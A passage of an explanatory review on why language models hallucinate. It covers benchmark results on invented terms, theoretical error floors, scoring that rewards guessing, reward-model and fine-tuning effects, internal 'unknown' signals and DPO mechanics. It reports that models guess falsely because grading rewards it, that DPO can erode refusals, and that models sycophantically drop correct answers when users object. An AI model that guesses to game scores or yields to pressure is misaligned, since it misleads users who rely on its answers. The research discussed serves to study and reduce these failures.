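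DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter reasoning model showed the same pattern, with rates of 15.2% and 64.0% on the two questions. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS's reasoning effort from low to medium, its rate on the questions about place fell from 80.4% to 67.5%. But at medium effort it finished only about half of those replies within the length limit, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones. At high effort it finished fewer than 5%. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that longer reasoning reduces false answers.

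Larger models were not reliably better. The table gives averages over the four kinds of question, for a sample of terms and a sample of names:

| Model family | Smallest tested | Middle sizes | Largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7B: 21% | 4B: 13%, 8B: 9%, 14B: 7% | 32B: 18% |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 8% | none | 70B: 22% |

Jung and Gonen did not isolate the cause. A larger model may have more material to build a plausible answer from, but models of different sizes in one family can also differ in their later training.

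Training on specialist text had no consistent effect either. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, treated invented medical terms as real in 47.2% of its replies, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, made this mistake more often than the original (76.0% against 66.8%). SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, also did worse than the original on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). People are likely to use such models for the kind of rare terminology that the test imitates.

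Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model than any of these, treated 28.6% of the invented names as real when asked what they were and 36.2% when asked where they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the replies, including its own and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Jung and Gonen compared its grades with those of four people on 120 replies. It agreed with the people at least as well as they agreed with one another, but the comparison did not test whether it was more lenient towards Gemini models.

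### Real but rare subjects

The models' abstention rates on invented and rare names were correlated, and they abstained in similar ways on both. When they abstained on common subjects, they more often presumed that the thing was real and said, for example, that it had no particular date or place. This is often sensible, since a chemical reaction or a legal principle may not have a location.

For real subjects, however, Jung and Gonen measured only whether the models abstained, not whether their answers were true. A model that answers 80% of questions about rare subjects might be right on most of them or on almost none. The correlation between invented and rare names therefore does not show how often models answer falsely about rare ones.

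Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest rates on invented names, but they also declined more often than most of the other models when the subject was common. Part of their advantage therefore comes from general caution rather than good judgement. Measuring how much useful information this caution withholds requires questions with known answers.

### Hard expert questions

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has questions of this kind. Its original version contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so 28.0 is wrong and 25 is partly correct.

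Jackson and colleagues used an automated system based on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, and tested them on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. The results therefore describe performance on difficult questions and provide little evidence about everyday ones. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025, so the missing knowledge is mostly obscure rather than new. The researchers told models in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If a model answers that it does not know and then suggests two possible names, the reply counts as an abstention.

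In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not correct) were 64% and 81%, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36%, but Jackson and colleagues reported a lower hallucination rate for it, 48%. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon combined much higher accuracy (54%) with an even higher hallucination rate (88%), according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. It still ranked first on the score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with 13 points against 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to the model's accuracy.

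In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. By June, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but the model is so small that it probably could answer few of the questions correctly and declined almost all the others. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy.

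In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For 86 models, scores on the public questions were almost the same as on the private ones, so there is little sign that developers had trained their models on the public questions.

For the two newest models in the table below, Artificial Analysis reports right minus wrong and one other measure, and the remaining measures can be calculated from those two. The last column is an estimate for every model.

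| Model | Version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
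| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 5% |

High accuracy and a high hallucination rate often occur together. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, but it gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Because it answered most questions correctly, its wrong answers made up only 22% of the total. Claude 4.5 Haiku also answered 22% of all questions wrongly, but its accuracy was far lower.

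A model with a low hallucination rate can also be unreliable when it does answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was low because it declined most questions. When it answered, it was wrong about 58% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5 at 56%. On the same questions, Haiku gave fewer false answers than GPT-5, but any given answer was no more likely to be correct.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and was wrong on about 5%. If Claude Fable 5.1 had withheld answers at random until it answered the same share, it would have been wrong on about 15%, so answering fewer questions does not fully explain Carbon's low error rate. Either Carbon is better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, or the two models' knowledge differs in a way these totals do not show. Fable might come closer to Carbon's error rate if it withheld its least confident answers instead,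 but Artificial Analysis does not report the figures needed to test this.

A model can know more without guessing more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model from the same developer, had a rate of 11%. Their accuracy was similar, although they took different versions of the test.

### Undisclosed training

None of these tests isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning, and the leading developers do not publish enough about their training to separate it from other causes. The fall in OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% could have come from preference pairs that favour admitting ignorance, reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers, different pretraining data, or a combination of these.

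Public weights alone are not enough to isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Google's Gemma 3 12B treated invented things as real more than four times as often as its older Gemma 2 9B, but the two models differ in size and generation as well as in fine-tuning. Jung and Gonen tested only finished chat models, so their results don't compare a model before and after any one training stage. Kini and colleagues' pairs are closer to a controlled comparison, but they concern training for reasoning. To measure the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers need to test the same model immediately before and after that stage, using the same questions and prompt.

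## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Suppose someone asks a chat model for the birthday of a person whose date of birth appeared once in its training text, in an obituary. Pretraining has taught the model that the answer should be a date, but probably not which date. Fine-tuning may have taught it to answer such questions anyway. The network may contain a signal that the name is unfamiliar, but the signal can be too weak to stop the answer. These three explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of the same process. The way developers score models may also help explain why guessing persists.

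### A floor on errors after pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. They start from a task that looks easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imagined test, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the pretraining text, and half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. They then prove that

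error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that has a probability above the threshold and the same share for real text.

The rule can misclassify a statement in two ways:

- It accepts an error. This happens only if the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up just 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there.
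- It rejects a valid statement. If much of the real text falls below the threshold, a model with a small δ must also produce low-probability statements about as often. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because it rewards the model for giving real text a high probability. If δ were large, the model could do better just by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor.

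For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the floor depends on the singleton rate. This is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, not counting examples that abstain. It estimates how often a new question will concern something absent from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

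Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, ignoring leap years. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements are singletons and δ is zero. The term 2/|E| subtracts about 0.5 percentage points. With a billion birthday statements, the term in N subtracts another 0.5 points, which leaves a floor of about 19%. With a million, it subtracts almost 12 points, which leaves a floor of about 8%. The often-quoted rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations therefore holds only approximately, and only for very large collections.

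The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when any of these assumptions fails. They also assume that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for facts a model can partly infer, such as a person's nationality from their name.

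We can learn little from the floor about facts that appear many times. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as expected from a singleton rate near zero. But they often invent references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), a revised version of the paper, suggests that models invent references because they represent the facts poorly, not because data is missing.

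### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The floor applies only to calibrated models, and a chat model need not stay calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output differs greatly from ordinary text, so its δ is large. Fine-tuning can move a chat model in the same direction.

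*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this account and attributes hallucination to the architecture of language models. It objects that the account assumes a model can represent facts, detect when one is missing and adjust its output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that some hallucination is inevitable and that poor grading adds to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper of the same name, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

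Gaps in a model's knowledge are inevitable, but a gap leads to a false answer only if the model answers. The main disagreement is over whether a model can detect its own gaps well enough to abstain at the right times, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How grading rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach models to abstain more, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with invented facts could earn 5 or 6.

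Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A model that is 80% sure would therefore gain 0.2 points on average by answering at the 75% threshold, but lose 1 point at the 90% threshold. Terven and colleagues' scoring, described earlier, is the same rule on a different scale. Kalai and colleagues' proposal is new in that it states the penalty in the prompts of existing mainstream benchmarks, so that the model can take it into account.

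The *Nature* version tests two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without an instruction that makes guessing free:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guessing is free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guessing is free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

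Without the instruction to answer, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than it had without the instruction, with roughly 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. When it could abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with about 9% of the added ones. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and abstaining lowered its accuracy score.

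Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
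| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more errors than random abstention would have. With the safeguard, 14% of GPT-5's replies were wrong. If GPT-5 had withheld the same number of answers at random, about 27% would have been wrong. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

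Stating a penalty of 1 point in the prompt also raised average scores without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. But all four models still guessed too often when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points. Their scores were negative, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

The experiments show that common benchmarks reward guessing and that models respond somewhat to a stated penalty, but not that benchmark scores caused any particular model to guess habitually. Showing that would require training the same model under different rewards.

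### The default for unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues ran such an experiment on a small scale with Llama 2 7B. When a model trains on a familiar example, it can use what it has already learned to predict the answer. With an unfamiliar example it can't, but it can still learn what sort of answer tends to follow such questions. Kang and colleagues define an intelligent "blind guess" as the distribution of answers that, when used for every question, gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

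The first test of this used SFT on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, split evenly. Both models tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

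For TriviaQA, they varied which training examples had "I don't know" as the answer:

| Familiar training examples | Unfamiliar training examples | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Right answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Right answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Mix of right answers and "I don't know" | The same mix | No change in how often the model said "I don't know" |

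The last two models trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but only one learned to give them when it didn't know the answer, so these training examples have to match what the particular model doesn't know. The first row shows the usual way to build a training set, which teaches the model to guess even though every answer in the set is true.

Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two sets of rewards:

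| Rewards | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining costs as much as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Abstaining is free | +2 | −3 | 0 |

If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. When abstaining earns −3, answering is better for any p above zero. When abstaining earns 0, answering is better only if p is above 0.6. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.6, since halving the rewards gives 1 for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, and t/(1 − t) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining when abstaining earns −3 but worse when it earns 0.

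The models behaved as expected from these sums. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the first set of rewards increasingly guessed, while the one trained with the second increasingly abstained. Only the reward for abstaining differed, so this is stronger evidence that incentives can create a habit of guessing than a survey of benchmarks is. However, the evidence comes from one small model on two narrow tasks, and Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar.

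### Reward models guess too

The reward models that score answers in RLHF also have gaps in their knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. In every training set, half of the familiar answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. When they were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

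When a reward model scores an answer too high, it does more damage than when it scores one too low, because it rewards the chat model for inventing facts. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues built a "conservative" reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on Llama 2 7B's own answers. Where Llama lacked knowledge, its answers were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts that Llama could not verify.

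| Task | SFT only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, share of facts that are true | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots, share of facts that are true | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so it did not improve just by writing less. Its answers on unfamiliar subjects became vaguer, though. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with conservative rewards mentioned only a series of short films with puppets.

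### What new facts do to old knowledge

Training a model to give answers it doesn't know might also damage its answers to questions it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). For each question, they prompted the model with ten different sets of four solved examples, and collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right every time. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

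The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy was lower the more of them there were. A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

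accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

When half the facts in a training set are known to the model and half are unknown, learning all the known facts adds about 3.7 percentage points to accuracy, and learning all the unknown ones then subtracts about 4.2. The drop was largest for a model trained only on unknown facts, whose accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. The accuracy of a model trained only on highly known facts fell from 98.7% to 98.4%.

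*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and lists studies that found it in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a different main cause from the usual explanation, which had been that such training teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows. In their basic test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 93% accuracy on known questions outside the training set, then lost about 15 points as it learned new facts.

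To find out why learning new facts makes models forget old ones, researchers taught models facts about invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names, since a general habit of answering should have caused forgetting with both kinds of name. This fits a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

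These results don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues, because the two studies concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count wrong answers to questions the model used to answer correctly, while Kang and colleagues study what a model does with questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can therefore both damage old knowledge and make guessing the default.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, and it still learned almost all the new facts. They compare this penalty to those that keep a model close to its starting point in some preference training. DPO's frozen reference model has a similar purpose, but neither study tested DPO. Gekhman and colleagues say only that preference pairs might introduce new facts in the same way.

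### Signals of unfamiliarity inside the network

A model can abstain at the right times only if it has some internal signal that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

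They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many separate features, each with its own direction. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the real film *12 Angry Men* and another on the invented "20 Angry Men". The clearest features were in the middle layers.

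To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed them in the chat models:

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.
- Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. Asked about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the model normally declined, but with this change it invented an answer.

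The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The changes to the internal state were also large, about twice its normal size. The results show that the features can control abstention, but not that they always do so in ordinary use.

The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet changing those features also altered the chat model's behaviour. This suggests that the signal comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning connects it to abstention. The finding partly answers the objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*, since these models do detect missing knowledge to some extent. The signal also affects recall. Attention heads move information between words, and some of them retrieve facts about a name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it.

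### From the signal to the answer

A model can recognize a gap in its knowledge and still answer, as GPT-OSS 20B did when asked about invented names. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how the decision to answer or abstain goes wrong in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One study compared a model's score for the most likely word that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely word that would begin an abstention, just before the model wrote its first word. The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The answer score minus the abstention score was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, the answer score was still higher for between 11% and 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending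 on the model.

Next, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every processing block between the attention layers, and trained only the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They repeated this with pressure to open all the gates and with pressure to close them. A median of 5.2% of the components resisted the pressure, and they call these the commit-abstain circuit. Components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. In their account, the later components often fail to overturn a decision to answer that has already built up.

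The labels "abstention" and "commitment" simplify what the components do. Removing the abstention components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment components, which also made models much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. These changes nearly offset each other, so the intervention made the model abstain more often without really improving it.

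A small classifier that read the individual components classified 81.4% of the questions correctly, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own leaning, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two collections outside its training data, it still improved accuracy by 6.9 points on average. The models therefore contain more information about whether they should answer than they use.

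In one of this study's three main benchmarks, the unanswerable questions have no definite answer. In the other two, they come with passages that lack the necessary information. None of the benchmarks tests obscure facts, such as a birthday that appeared once in pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues' results are closer evidence for those. If this study's findings also hold for such facts, fine-tuning could reduce both false answers and needless abstentions by making better use of signals the model already has, without adding any knowledge.

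## What does DPO change in a model's answers?

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers. Its formula does not depend on whether the chosen answer is true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the aim of such training with a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Whether DPO achieves this depends on the preference pairs and on which answers become more likely when the rejected answer becomes less likely.

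### From preferences to a loss

The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, which explains comparisons by giving each answer a score, or reward, r. A rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The second ingredient is the goal of RLHF, which is to maximize

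average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β allows large changes. With β = 0.1, suppose one answer has a reward 0.2 higher than another. Raters would prefer it only 55% of the time, but its probability relative to the other answer rises by a factor of e², or 7.4.

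Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the equation for the reward:

r = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt and so the same Z(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

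loss = −ln σ(βm), where m = ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The chosen answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The margin m measures how much more the chosen answer has gained in log-probability than the rejected one since training began. At the start, the model π equals the reference model π_ref, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

### How hard each pair pushes

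Each step of training pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The strength of both pushes is β × σ(−βm). With β = 0.1, it falls as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Weight of the push | Chance that the chosen answer wins, as implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 88% |
| 40 | 0.002 | 98% |

A margin of 20 means that the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 485 million. For answers of 200 tokens, this takes an average log-probability change of only 0.1 per token. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is necessary, since a simpler version without it could make the model's text degenerate.

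DPO's weight on a pair of answers never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin between them even when the model already ranks them correctly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a small DPO step makes an answer more likely when its true chance of winning is higher than the chance the model implies. If raters preferred an answer 88% of the time, training would stop widening the margin at 20. But a typical data set contains each pair once, with one label, so the chosen answer appears to win every time, and there is no finite margin at which training would stop. Capped-margin DPO, a later variant, limits how far the margin can grow.

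### Both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on a difference. Suppose a model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.10 each, and consider two possible results of training:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result 1 | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.800 | 2.0 | 0.598 |
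| Result 2 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.958 | 2.0 | 0.598 |

The loss improves by the same amount in both cases. If the chosen answer is the true one, the model becomes more truthful in the first case. In the second, the true answer becomes less likely, and a probability mass of 0.158 moves to other answers, some of which may be false.

The second result is common in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement. They produced it in the simplest possible setting, by training on a single prompt with answers of one token each. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs:

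| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" in other spellings, but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No" in other spellings, but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

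In the first row, the answers that became more likely mean the same thing as the chosen one, so the change is harmless. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made an answer with the opposite meaning more likely. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels in the subtraction, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

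For longer answers, they derived a score for how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers in a pair. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, though in the low-scoring groups they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

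Displacement can undo the behaviour the pairs are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. The same could happen when both answers in a pair are versions of "I don't know". However, admitting ignorance is different from refusing an unsafe request, and the experiment did not test it.

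*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the tendency of the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities to fall together. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the way DPO pushes down rejected answers. However, DPO often improves models' results on general benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in those settings. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is therefore a reason to check which answers became more likely, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has become less truthful.

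### Other losses, and RLHF

Several variants of DPO change the shape of its loss. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares four of them with DPO on factual accuracy. In the table, m is the same margin as before, and a is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) for a single answer.

| Method | Loss | Main difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | (m − 1/(2β))² | Aims for a fixed margin, which is 5 when β = 0.1, and pulls the model back if it goes further |
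| RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) | max(0, 1 − βm) | Pushes with constant strength and stops at a fixed margin, which is 10 when β = 0.1 |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w)/π(y_l)]) − ln π(y_w) | Needs no reference model, and its second term directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | 1 − σ(β(a − z)) for a good answer, 1 − σ(β(z − a)) for a bad one | Needs only single answers labelled good or bad, and compares each with the model's overall drift z from the reference model |

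IPO and RSO don't keep widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers indefinitely, but they still depend only on that gap, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. The second term of CPO is a form of SFT on the chosen answer. Adding such a term to DPO prevented the collapse in refusals, although removing pairs with similar answers led to a higher refusal rate. None of the five losses includes a measure of whether an answer is true.

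RLHF has the same ideal solution as DPO, but in RLHF the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. If probability moves to a false third answer, the model will sometimes write that answer, and the reward model can give it a low score. Ordinary DPO lacks this correction because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. The correction works only if the reward model gives the false answer a low score, and Kang and colleagues' experiments showed that reward models can overrate unfamiliar claims.

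*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that RLHF handles prompts unlike the preference data better than DPO does. DPO is more stable and uses less memory, since it keeps two models loaded instead of four. The survey also reports that models trained with either method can exploit shortcuts such as length and style.

### Learning whatever separates the pairs

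DPO can train a model on an unnoticed difference between the preferred and rejected answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, here meaning dropping a correct answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 dropped its correct answer in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after DPO.

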